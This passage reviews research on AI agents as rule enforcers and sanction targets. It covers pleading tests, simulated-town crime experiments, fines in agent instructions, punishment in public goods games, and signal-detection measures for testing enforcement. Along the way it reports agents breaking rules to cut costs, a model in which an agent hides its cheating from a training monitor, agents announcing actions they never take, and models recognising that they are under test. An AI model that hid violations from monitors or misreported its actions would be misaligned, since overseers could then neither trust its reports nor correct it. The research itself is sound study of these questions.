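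Constituents may also have power over the agent, and neither the Reddit posts nor the court cases reproduce this. Neither these experiments nor the workplace game in which some managers traded favours for votes varies whether the enforcer needs the wrongdoer's approval while keeping the facts the same.

In one experiment, agents did hesitate to harm a member of their own group. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) had agents vote on laws for a fishery that could not feed everyone. A law to exile members passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the person it would remove immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the law postponed removal until a future crisis. The members facing exile had broken no rule, so reluctance was reasonable. But an enforcer that approves a strict penalty in general might also hesitate to apply it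 to someone it deals with.

### Pleas and new claims

The closest test of an appeal to an enforcer, *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses much newer models. The researchers wrote 130 requests, including refunds and insurance claims, that the written criteria clearly ruled out because one required item was missing. The models saw the criteria, a sheet of verified facts and a customer's note that the instructions labelled as unverified. The researchers varied only what the customer wrote and when.

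Pleading had little effect on the agents' decisions. In the first message, emotional appeals, arguments and insults that added no new facts raised wrongful approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. After a refusal, polite persistence and emotional appeals succeeded no more than 1.9 percent of the time. Three combinations of model and reasoning setting received third and fourth messages about requests they had already refused, and they approved one request in 782 attempts. These were all single conversations, so the results don't show what would happen over months of dealing with the same customer.

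New factual claims were much more effective, even though the customer offered no proof. Claude Haiku 5.5, Seed-2.0-Mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna all accepted some false claims that the missing item existed. They accepted these claims 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the claim followed a refusal than when the same words came with a fresh request. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the study, approved none of the requests.

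The models seem to have treated the later message as newer evidence. When Yao and colleagues added a line saying that the records had been checked again and had not changed, most of the advantage of sending the claim separately disappeared for three of the four model families. These approvals therefore look more like factual errors than mercy. The AI referee that accepted rebuttals so readily had no verified facts to check them against, and a paper's quality is harder to establish than whether a receipt exists.

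The customers in this experiment were asking for approval, not trying to escape a sanction, and a model might respond differently to someone facing a ban. The result still suggests that an enforcer should check new claims before reconsidering a decision. An instruction to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified cut wrongful approvals after a refusal to 5.2 percent or less in three model families. But it also reduced justified approvals by Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, from 86.2 to 76.7 percent of requests where the verified records confirmed the missing item.

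## Whether punishment deters when the offenders are AI agents

People often change their plans to avoid a sanction. AI agents that shop, bid or file claims for someone else might not, and a refund desk or marketplace may have to deal with both. If sanctions don't change what these agents do, an enforcer that skips a sanction loses less deterrence than it would with people, but it may still leave the harm in place and the offender free to repeat the offense.

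### Four purposes of a sanction

Suppose a customer's shopping agent keeps returning worn clothes and claiming they are unworn. The shop could suspend the agent's right to return goods for six months to deter it from lying again. The suspension also disables the agent, which can't return anything during those months whatever it intends. The shop could repair the harm by taking back the refunds it has already paid. Announcing the suspension would signal to other customers and their agents that the shop enforces the rule.

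Punishment can disable an offender or repair harm even if the offender doesn't react, but deterrence and signalling depend on somebody reacting, and language models may react less than people. A model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its answers, normally stay fixed while it works. A sanction can therefore change the model's next action only through text it reads, such as an instruction describing the penalty or a record of past sanctions. To deter the model, the sanction must also interfere with a goal the model has. The agent's owner might also react, by rewriting its instructions or replacing it, but simulations without owners leave this out.

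### An agent that ignored its sanctions

The most direct test is *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which re-implemented Emergence World, the simulated town where nobody enforced the rules, and added working sanctions. The town's ten agents ran on Grok 4.20, took one turn per simulated hour, and could punch, intimidate, steal and burn buildings. A victim or witness could report a crime, and if the software accepted the report as proven, it penalised the offender immediately.

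The researchers have an interest in the outcome because two of them designed CoordX, the record-keeping system they were testing, and all three designed the rules it uses to accept or refuse actions. They registered their hypotheses before each study and published every run, which makes selective reporting less of a concern.

In an early version, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they seldom did. The next study let them report from anywhere. It compared witness reports with a shared record in which every action left a signed entry, using five two-day runs of each:

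| | Witness reports | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by an agent called Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

The difference between 42 and 92 percent comes mostly from the experiment's design. The software could confirm every accurate report from the shared record, and the three reports it rejected matched no crime. For witness reports, it decided at random, with odds set by the share of similar crimes that lead to legal action in New South Wales (48.6 percent for intimidation, for example). The experiment therefore shows how agents behaved when proof was more or less certain, and isn't evidence that witnesses are unreliable.

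Sanctions seemed to have little effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Of the eight sanctions with no later crime, seven came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time to commit another.

However, this mainly tested a single character. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback. It also committed a crime about every two hours on average, so it would often have reoffended quickly anyway. A better measure would compare how soon Anchor reoffended after being sanctioned for a crime and after crimes that nobody reported.

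The sanctions were also too rare to deter an agent that weighed gains against penalties. Intimidating someone earned an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report took away 210. Crime leads to a net loss on average only if more than 38 percent of crimes are sanctioned, and agents reported only about a third of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate the expected penalty at 69 points with the shared record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the 80 gained, so Becker's model would predict continued crime in both cases. These figures don't show that Anchor weighed gains against penalties. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in the earlier study, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

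The other nine agents give more reason to believe in deterrence, since their crimes fell from 28 to 11 when proof became certain. The earlier study also had a version without enforcement, in which these nine agents committed 39 crimes, compared with 18 with witness reports and 9 with the shared record. Total crime was still higher with enforcement, because Anchor committed about 250 crimes in each version with enforcement and 152 in the version without it.

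Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction in crimes in the later study to the other agents alone. But Anchor accounted for 19 of the 36 fewer crimes, although its crimes fell by a much smaller proportion than the other agents' did. Neither change is reliable, because the number of crimes varied enormously between runs with the same rules. In the earlier study, the shared-record version had 2 crimes in one run and 123 in another.

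If enforcement deterred the agents, it probably did so more through what they had read about it in their instructions than through the sanctions themselves. Agents with the shared record read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read that it might be proven. In the later study, the nine agents received only three sanctions between them, so few of them can have learned from being punished.

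### Fines in an agent's instructions

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) varied such instructions in an experiment. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, they had twelve models choose a vendor for a company. The instructions mentioned a state regulation that favoured vendors with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 for toner cartridges, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster. Complying cost the company at least $2,400.

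The researchers varied how firmly the instructions stated the rule and what they said about fines. A small fine meant $2,400 and an "unlikely but possible" audit. A large one meant $7,200 and a "likely" audit. Across all the combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the least compliant model to 89.5 percent for the most compliant. The table gives results for five models that reacted strongly to a small fine in at least one version:

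| Model | Rule requires certification, no fine mentioned | Same rule, small fine | Rule announced without a command, no fine mentioned | Same rule, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

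Telling an agent about a penalty can make it less likely to obey, which Okamoto and colleagues call the enforcement information paradox. They compare it to a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini of daycare centres that introduced a fine for collecting children late. Parents then came late more often, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

The paper describes the paradox as appearing in every model, but five of the twelve always complied with the direct requirement even when they knew the fine was small. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so a drop of a few points, like Kimi's from 100 to 93, could easily be chance, though the large drops are less likely to be.

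Okamoto and colleagues argue that ordinary deterrence cannot explain why adding a small fine lowers compliance. Whether it can depends on what penalty the model assumed beforehand. A model that reads "requires" may expect serious consequences for disobeying. Learning that the audit is unlikely and the fine small then lowers the expected penalty, to about $480 if the chance of an audit is 20 percent. An agent that compares this with the $2,400 it would save would break the rule. Gemini's behaviour fits this explanation, since it returned to full compliance when the fine was large and the audit likely.

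But the wording of the rule must have mattered too, not just the calculation of expected fines. Gemini complied only 18 percent of the time when the instructions said that certification was not mandatory but that uncertified vendors might cost extra, even though the fine was just as large and just as likely.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the certainty or the severity of punishment matters more to AI agents, because each larger fine came with a more likely audit. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the study *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they expected harsher punishment. That study tested single decisions, so it doesn't show how agents behave after being punished.

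In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid the fine, not the agent. The agent could respond to the fine because its job was to save the company money. This is useful for regulators, who can fine companies, but the company can also cancel the effect. When the instructions included a board policy of minimising costs, Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma 4 complied no more than 4 percent of the time, however large the fine. When the rule was only announced, the fine was small and a colleague mentioned an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time.

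For some of these models, stating only the rule deterred violations better than adding that violators would probably go unpunished and would otherwise face a light penalty. An enforcer that is lenient in practice may therefore do further harm by announcing its leniency.

### News of another agent's punishment

A sanction that does not change the offender's behavior may still influence other agents. In the same experiment, some agents read that another company's agent had been fined. When the rule was merely announced and the fine was small, this news raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 percent. It made no clear difference to GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model. News that another agent had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 41 percentage points for Nemotron and 28 for Grok, but had no statistically significant effect on the other ten models.

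These results support signalling more clearly than those from the simulated town. The news may have made an audit seem more likely, or shown that the authorities took the rule seriously. Either way, one publicised sanction could influence many agents that were never sanctioned. Skipping a sanction would then lose that influence, even if the offender itself could not be deterred. But the agents read about the fine in their instructions. In practice, somebody would have to tell them, because a sanction known only to its target would not influence the others.

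Without such a message, agents don't necessarily learn from what happens around them. In the last study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the town's agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. In one version, the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat. It let 71 crimes by its own agent Anchor go through, rejected all 42 complaints about its agents, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations.

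Complaints from the other two organisations' agents rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected the victims to give up on reporting. No agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, although they could have. A likely reason is that their instructions still said that a reported crime "is proven from the record". Two days may also be too short for agents to lose faith in an institution.

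This limits the damage from lenient enforcement in one respect, since victims keep filing reports that a better enforcer could act on. It also means that AI agents' lack of protest is poor evidence that the enforcer is fair.

### Groups that punished and gave less

Letting agents punish each other may increase the behaviour that punishment is meant to deter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran Fehr and Gächter's ten-round public goods game with groups of four copies of the same model. In one version, players could also spend up to ten points punishing each of the others, and each point spent took three from the punished player.

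The students had contributed more when they could punish. Of the nine models that allowed a comparison, four contributed significantly less in the final round with punishment than without it, by as much as about 11 of the 20 points each player received. Contributions also tended to fall more in groups that spent more on punishment. Bin Tareaf concludes that the models understand how to punish but respond to punishment in the opposite way from people.

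Another explanation is that most of these groups had little free-riding to deter. Human players tend to give less over the course of the game, and by the end they give about 15 percent of what they receive. Without punishment, eight of the eleven models with complete results still gave at least 78 percent in the final round. Punishment therefore had little room to raise contributions, but it could still lower them.

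The two models that never bought punishment, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are not good examples of leniency either, because they may have had nobody obvious to punish. When punishment was unavailable, Qwen3-8B contributed everything in the first and last rounds of every run, and Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half. If they behaved the same way when they could punish, no player gave less than the others.

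The punishment may also have penalized the wrong players. Teo found that several sizes of Qwen 2.5, including two used in Bin Tareaf's experiment, punished high contributors more than low ones. If generous players lose points for being generous, it makes sense for them to give less. The word "punishment" is a less likely explanation, because contributions in Teo's study were no lower with that word than when the same penalty was called a "deduction". At some model sizes, contributions were highest with "punishment" out of the four labels tested.

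All of Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results provide little evidence about the leading models. They do give a reason to doubt that more punishment always means more deterrence. A group of agents that punishes freely but chooses its targets badly could do worse than one that never punishes.

### What remains when the officer leaves

If a sanction or a patrol has a lasting effect, an enforcer can relax occasionally without losing control. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested for such an effect in a traffic simulation where agents escaped from a burning café. While the fire threatened them, agents running on GPT-4o broke traffic rules in 81 percent of their decisions. After the researchers added two traffic officers, the agents followed the officers' instructions 94 percent of the time. At the café exit, where no officer stood,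 they broke the rules as often as before.

There were no officers on the following day, and agents broke the rules in 4 to 9 percent of decisions, depending on the model. According to the paper's introduction to earlier research, officers continue to deter violations after they leave, but according to its results section, they do not. The experiment can't settle this because there was no fire on the second day either, so the agents had little reason to break the rules. The researchers would have needed to withdraw the officers while the fire was still burning.

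The officers also did not sanction anyone. They gave instructions, so this is mostly a test of obedience. The researchers had told the agents to rate the risk of a sanction, on a scale from 1 to 100, at 70 to 95 within three squares of an officer and at 5 to 15 with no officer in sight. Unsurprisingly, then, agents close to an officer broke fewer rules.

A comparison group without these instructions gives slightly better evidence. In another scenario, agents who were late for a meeting saw two people cross against a red light. GPT-4o agents in the comparison group followed them 58 percent of the time when there was no officer, and 42 percent the next day, when an officer stood nearby and said nothing. The officer may have deterred some of them, but they could also have behaved differently on the second day for other reasons. Yehia and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may notice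 or remember an officer differently.

A penalty could have a more lasting effect if developers used it in training, because training changes the model itself. But the change may not be the one they wanted. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) mathematically models an agent that faces some tasks it can solve and some it cannot. In its main example, the training monitor detects 90 percent of open cheating but only 10 percent of concealed cheating. After the developer introduces a penalty, the agent works honestly on the solvable tasks and hides its cheating on the others. If the developer also rewards it enough for reporting that a task is unsolvable, it does so instead of cheating.

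The agent in that model is far simpler than a language model, so the result only suggests what could happen with language models. Still, it shows why a fall in detected violations is weak evidence of deterrence: an enforcer could look strict and successful because its sanctions taught offenders to hide their violations.

### Stopping the harm and undoing it

Blocking a forbidden action prevents harm more reliably than punishing it afterwards. In eight runs of the simulated town, the software blocked all 124 attempted crimes, and nobody came to harm from crime. Anchor made 109 of those attempts, so blocking did not change its behaviour any more than sanctions did.

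This success follows from the design, since an agent can't commit a crime that the software doesn't carry out. It also depends on listing every harmful action beforehand. In one run that allowed a limited amount of each crime, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and then turned to punching. The software couldn't block insults or lies, because it couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary messages.

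An ordinary central platform also prevented all crime through refusal, as long as its operator was honest. CoordX, the system that the researchers designed, made a difference only when the operator cheated, because it let each organisation check the others' actions for itself.

An enforcer that can't prevent an offense may be able to undo it. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, groups of agents shared a stock of fish, and a single greedy outsider exhausted it within two or three rounds. Social pressure failed to stop this. The groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better when a majority vote immediately returned the outsider's catch to the water, and this held in four model families. Returning the catch later or ejecting the outsider worked less well.

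An example suggests why timing matters. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season doubles, up to that limit. Four members catch 10 tonnes each and an outsider catches 50, leaving 10. If the group returns the 50 tonnes at once, 60 remain and the lake is full again next season. If the group only ejects the outsider, the next season starts with 20 tonnes, and the members would have to stop fishing for three seasons to refill the lake. If the group returned the catch at the start of that next season instead, the lake would hold 70 tonnes, because the returned fish would have missed a round of breeding.

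Immediate restitution repairs the harm even if the outsider tries again every round. It could also deter overfishing, since an agent that always loses its catch gains nothing, but it doesn't depend on deterrence, so the stock would be just as safe with an outsider like Anchor. The result may not carry over to irreversible harms, such as a leaked password. A majority could also vote to take an honest member's catch.

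In these groups, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. Talking may be enough when the offender is willing to listen, but a formal vote also works on an offender that isn't. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report a similar finding from a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed costly sanctions and a court.

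### What a lenient enforcer gives up

At the refund desk, these differences mean that some forms of leniency cost the shop much more than others. Suppose the shopping agent has instructions to maximise refunds and will go on lying whatever the shop does. Shortening its suspension from six months to one wouldn't make the agent more dishonest, but would give it five more months to make false claims. If the shop catches and refuses them all, it loses little beyond the time spent checking, but it loses the full refund on each false claim it pays.

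The shop's agent would also send no signal to other agents if it never told anyone about the sanctions it imposed. The purchasing experiment suggests that other agents might respond to news of sanctions, provided that their instructions don't push them to break the rule anyway. However, a warning to the shopping agent itself might have no effect if the agent never stores it or has no reason to heed it.

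The owner is often the better target for deterrence. An agent's instructions seem to influence its conduct more than a sanction does, and the owner can change them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents. A shop that bills the owner for an agent's false claims may therefore deter more of them than one that only penalises the agent. But this works only if the shop can identify the owner.

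## How to measure whether enforcement is right

A test of whether an enforcer sanctions too rarely needs a standard for how often it should sanction. That standard can be a written schedule of penalties, the decisions people would make, or the outcome for the group, and the same enforcer can meet one of these but not another.

### Choosing a standard

A written schedule is the easiest standard to apply, because software can compare each decision with it. Luo and colleagues did this in ReguSim, keeping separate records of the trader's order, the exchange's ruling and the monitor's verdict. But a schedule omits the unwritten standards that moderators of online communities apply, and it can't show whether a rule is sensible. For example, if a shop's rule is to suspend anyone who describes a worn item as unworn, an agent applies the rule correctly even when it suspends a customer who honestly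 confused two jackets.

Human decisions can cover such cases, but they include human mistakes. A model that matched the federal judges in the war crimes appeal would have let sympathy for the defendant override the precedent. People's answers also depend on the question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same things differently when asked about a fact than when asked whether something breaks a rule. Suppose a researcher asks people whether a jacket has a stain and counts every "yes" as a violation. The same people might have answered differently if asked whether the customer broke the shop's rule, so the test would hold the model to a standard that nobody had endorsed.

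The group's outcome shows whether enforcement achieves its purpose. Seyedin and colleagues ranked managers by their groups' earnings, but rewards can also raise earnings. An unjust manager can also score well on this measure. For example, a manager that punished a random worker whenever contributions fell might frighten everyone into contributing and so raise the group's earnings.

A test for under-enforcement should first compare the enforcer's decisions with the written schedule, if one exists, because the question is whether the enforcer did what the rule requires. Human decisions are most useful for comparison where the schedule leaves room for discretion. Outcomes can show whether the schedule needs changing.

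People might also expect a model to be gentler than a human enforcer. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Participants rated how socially appropriate it would be to reject each of 11 offers, and could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating. Some read that a person would decide, and others that a language model would decide on a person's behalf.

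The researchers had predicted that people would find rejection by a model less appropriate. Among the 1,001 Americans in this comparison, the ratings did not differ significantly, either overall or for any single offer once the researchers corrected for 11 comparisons. The largest gap was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. But in a separate experiment on dividing money, 1,153 British participants rated eight of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when a model chose them.

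These results give no sign that the public wants models to be more lenient than people, which supports holding both to the same standard. They don't show how often a model should punish. Also, the model in the game acts for the person who received the mean offer, so its role is closer to a victim's than to a moderator's.

### Measuring each step

A single sanction rate doesn't show where an enforcer fails. Suppose an agent notices the decisive fact in 90 percent of violations, judges 80 percent of those to be violations, and sanctions half of the ones it has judged to be violations. Its sanction rate is

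0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

If the agent noticed every violation, its rate would rise only from 0.36 to 0.40. If it instead judged every violation it noticed correctly, the rate would rise to 0.45. If it sanctioned every violation it recognised, the rate would double to 0.72. Another agent might notice only 40 percent of violations, judge 90 percent of those correctly and sanction every one it recognises. Its rate would also be 0.36, but it would mainly need to notice more violations, since it already sanctions all those it recognises.

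A researcher can estimate these shares by giving three copies of the model different tasks on the same 100 violations. The first lists the relevant facts, the second judges whether the customer broke the rule, and the third decides what to do. If the first lists the decisive fact in 90 cases, the second finds a violation in 72 and the third imposes a sanction in 36, the shares are 90/100, 72/90 and 36/72. This works only if the 36 sanctioned cases are among the 72 in which the second copy found a violation. If many are not, the agent is sanctioning people for some other reason, and multiplying the shares would be misleading.

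The researcher should count sanctions in the shop's records, not in the agent's messages. If the agent announces 36 suspensions and enters 30 in the accounts, the real sanction rate is 0.30.

### Separating discrimination from the decision threshold

The sanction rate also needs the false sanction rate beside it. Suppose two agents handle the same 1,000 cases, 100 of which are violations:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
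|---|---|---|
| Violators sanctioned, of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Innocent people sanctioned, of 900 | 9 | 180 |
| Sanction rate | 60% | 95% |
| False sanction rate | 1% | 20% |
| All cases decided correctly | 95.1% | 81.5% |

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of enforcement when violations are rare. Agent A scores higher than agent B on this measure, but so would an agent that never sanctioned anyone, because it would decide 90 percent of the cases correctly.

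Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a better comparison. Imagine that every case gives the agent some amount of evidence of guilt. The amounts for innocent people form a bell curve, and those for violators form another of the same width, further to the right. The agent sanctions whenever the evidence exceeds its decision threshold. Two numbers then describe the agent:

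d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the sanction rate and F is the false sanction rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.645. d′, or "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling violators from innocent people. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the agent requires more evidence than the midpoint, and a negative c means it requires less.

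For agent A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.01) is −2.326, so d′ is 2.58 and c is 1.04. For agent B, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 2.49 and c is −0.40. The agents distinguish violators from innocent people about equally well. With this many cases, the difference of 0.09 in d′ is a third of its standard error, whereas the difference of 1.44 in c is about ten times its standard error. If agent A lowered its threshold until it sanctioned 20 percent of innocent people, it would catch about 96 percent of violators, close to agent B's 95 percent. Teaching agent A to recognise violations would therefore be the wrong remedy for its low sanction rate.

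The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Agent B misses 35 fewer violations than agent A but sanctions 171 more innocent people, so it is better only if a missed violation does more than about 4.9 times (171/35) as much harm as a false sanction. A shop that loses a jacket with each missed lie and a regular customer with each false suspension would probably prefer agent A.

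The answer also depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were violations and both agents kept the same rates, a missed violation would have to be about 54 times as bad as a false sanction for agent B to be better. If 500 were violations, it would have to be only about half as bad. An agent with the same error rates in both places can therefore be too lenient on a site where fraud is common and too harsh on a forum where violations are rare.

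Real models show the same pattern as the two agents. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, on a test of when to use a software tool. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of case, tool needed and tool not needed, was almost identical at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

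Instructions seem to change the threshold more than they change discrimination. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used the same formulas to study how 13 models refuse unsafe requests. Average c fell from 0.55 when the instructions emphasised answering to 0.30 when they emphasised refusing, and it fell for every model. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied by model. Clearer instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but did not reliably improve how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. The results are least certain for the three newest proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received only 28 to 30 requests per condition. Refusing a request is different from punishing someone, but if enforcers behave similarly, a shop could make a lenient agent stricter by rewriting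 its instructions, and the agent would then also impose more false sanctions.

The formulas assume bell curves of equal width, which may not fit a particular model, so a careful researcher would measure the agent under several instructions and check whether d′ stays about the same. The formulas also give no finite value for z when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. A common correction adds half a case to each count of sanctions and one case to each total. An agent that sanctions all of 100 violators then gets a z of 2.58, while one that sanctions all of ten gets only 1.69, which reflects the weaker evidence from a small test.

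### Severity, consistency and threats

A one-month suspension and a six-month suspension count equally in the sanction rate. To measure severity, a researcher can divide each penalty by the one in the schedule and report how many of the ratios are below 1 and how many are above. The average alone can hide errors in both directions. If the schedule sets a six-month suspension, an agent that suspends half of violators for one month and half for 11 months still averages six.

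Repeat offences need their own measure. Suppose the schedule sets a warning for the first violation, one month for the second and six months for the third. An agent that always imposes one month is too harsh on the first violation, correct on the second and too lenient on the third. To detect this, the researcher can present the same violation with zero, one or two earlier violations on record. Some records should belong to another customer with a similar name, since an agent that escalates for the wrong person is over-enforcing. The agent should also have to look up some of the records itself, to expose memory failures like Luna's.

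Matched cases can show whether an enforcer responds to the right facts. Hu and colleagues changed one irrelevant detail of a case at a time and gave the model each version separately so that it could not compare them. They also distinguish bias from unequal accuracy. If the correct sentence is 12 months for both a man and a woman, a model that gives the man 15 months and the woman 9 is clearly biased, but comparing the sizes of its errors would not reveal this because both are three months.

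Changing only the decisive fact is just as useful. Dong and colleagues wrote pairs of questions in which the same tool helps in one situation and harms in the other, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. In the refund test, the customer's message and the jacket would stay the same, and only the photograph would change, from stained to clean. An agent that gives both customers the same answer has ignored the decisive evidence. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researcher should also repeat identical cases and check whether the verdict changes more often when a fact changes than when nothing does.

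An enforcer that threatens people and then does nothing may teach them to ignore it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) separated a player's private plan, public announcement and final action in repeated games. In the conditions with the most deception, players had already planned in private to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they later broke. A researcher could use the same three stages to find out whether an enforcer that didn't carry out a threat was bluffing or changed its mind.

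If agents choose their own threats, one that threatens rarely and only in easy cases could have a perfect record of carrying them out. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) avoids a similar problem with promises by assigning the announcements, so that every model has the same opportunities to break them. For the refund test, the researcher could insert a message in which the agent threatens a six-month suspension, then have the customer lie again. But a model may not treat a threat it didn't choose as its own. It would be worth testing both chosen and inserted threats, and including some customers who heed them, because suspending those customers anyway would be a different failure.

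### Building the test

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose that evaluators put models through controlled games before companies let them make consequential decisions. The evaluators would vary the payoffs, roles and wording and compare the models' choices with those of people. A test of the refund agent could follow the same approach:

1. Create violations whose truth is certain. The researcher writes, say, 200 returns in which the customer lied about wearing the item, from obvious lies to subtle ones. Real cases would be more natural, but nobody may know for sure who lied.

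2. Pair each violation with an innocent case that looks like it. A stained jacket might come with a courier's damage report, or a creased shirt with a shop record showing that it left the warehouse that way. If all the innocent cases were easy, d′ would be too high and the test would say little about difficult ones.

3. Vary the price of a sanction. Suspending a customer should cost the agent nothing in some versions and part of its own budget in others, to separate thrift from mercy. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o hardly responded to payoffs in their own games, so an unchanged sanction rate could also mean that the model ignores prices.

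4. Include an action that helps the customer, such as issuing a credit that the shop owes. Of the 21 open models whose thresholds Dong and colleagues could measure well, 18 were reluctant to recommend acting even when no one would be punished. An agent that fails to issue credits as often as it fails to impose suspensions is passive, not lenient.

5. Vary the plea and keep the facts fixed. The customer might say nothing, apologise, describe hardship or insult the agent, without adding any information relevant to the rule.

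6. Give people the same cases. They need the same instructions, evidence and range of penalties, and some of them should have worked at a refund desk. The researcher should report how often they disagree with each other as well as their average decision.

7. Repeat every version with fresh copies of the model. To estimate a sanction rate near 50 percent to within five percentage points requires almost 400 independent cases. Running 20 cases 20 times each gives 400 answers but still only 20 situations, so more cases are usually worth more than more repetitions.

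Results for pleading should include how often verdicts change in each direction, as well as the average change. In Wu's jury experiment, hearing the defendant made Kimi K2 Instruct's verdicts only 0.09 points more severe on average, but 13.7 percent of its verdicts became lighter and 14.0 percent became heavier, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose by 0.05 points, but it changed only about half as many verdicts. Some of these changes may be random, which is another reason to repeat identical cases.

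Teo shows why a comparison between models and people needs results from both groups with and without the option to punish. In the original experiment with people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but in the six sizes of Qwen 2.5 it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Comparing contributions only in the version with punishment would have mixed the effect of punishment with how much people and models contribute without it.

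The researcher should also choose the passing score before seeing the results, because otherwise it would be easy to pick whichever measure makes the preferred agent look best. A shop that considers a missed lie twice as bad as a false suspension can count each missed lie as two errors and each false suspension as one, then add up the errors for each agent and for its current staff.

Chen and colleagues recommend that a certificate cover one combination of model version, instructions, tools, field of use and decision-making powers, and expire when any of these changes. Even a routine update can matter. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds on opposite sides of zero, meaning that one was reluctant to act and the other too ready to.

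### How a test can mislead

A test may have too few wrongdoers, as in the GPT-4o groups without free-riders or the simulated town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, where one agent committed most of the crimes. Researchers can solve this by scripting the violators, which lets them decide how many there are and how they differ.

An agent may also lack the means to enforce the rule, like the workplace manager facing three free-riders. Researchers can check this by ordering the agent to suspend a named account. If it can't, a sanction rate of zero doesn't measure its willingness. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gives agents working tools and judges the changes they make in a simulated economy rather than what they write. This also exposes agents that announce an action without taking it.

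A model might withhold a sanction because it considers the rule unjust. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) provide some evidence against this explanation in *Blind Refusal*. They asked models to help people get around rules that were deeply unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. Models may therefore defer to bad rules more than they resist them, although declining to help a rule-breaker is easier than punishing one. To check, a researcher could include a few absurd rules and have separate copies of the model rate each rule's fairness. If the agent is lenient only under rules the copies consider unfair, its leniency is wrong only if the standard requires an enforcer to apply such rules.

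Models can often tell that they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Because the researchers asked directly, the results don't show whether models think about this unprompted.

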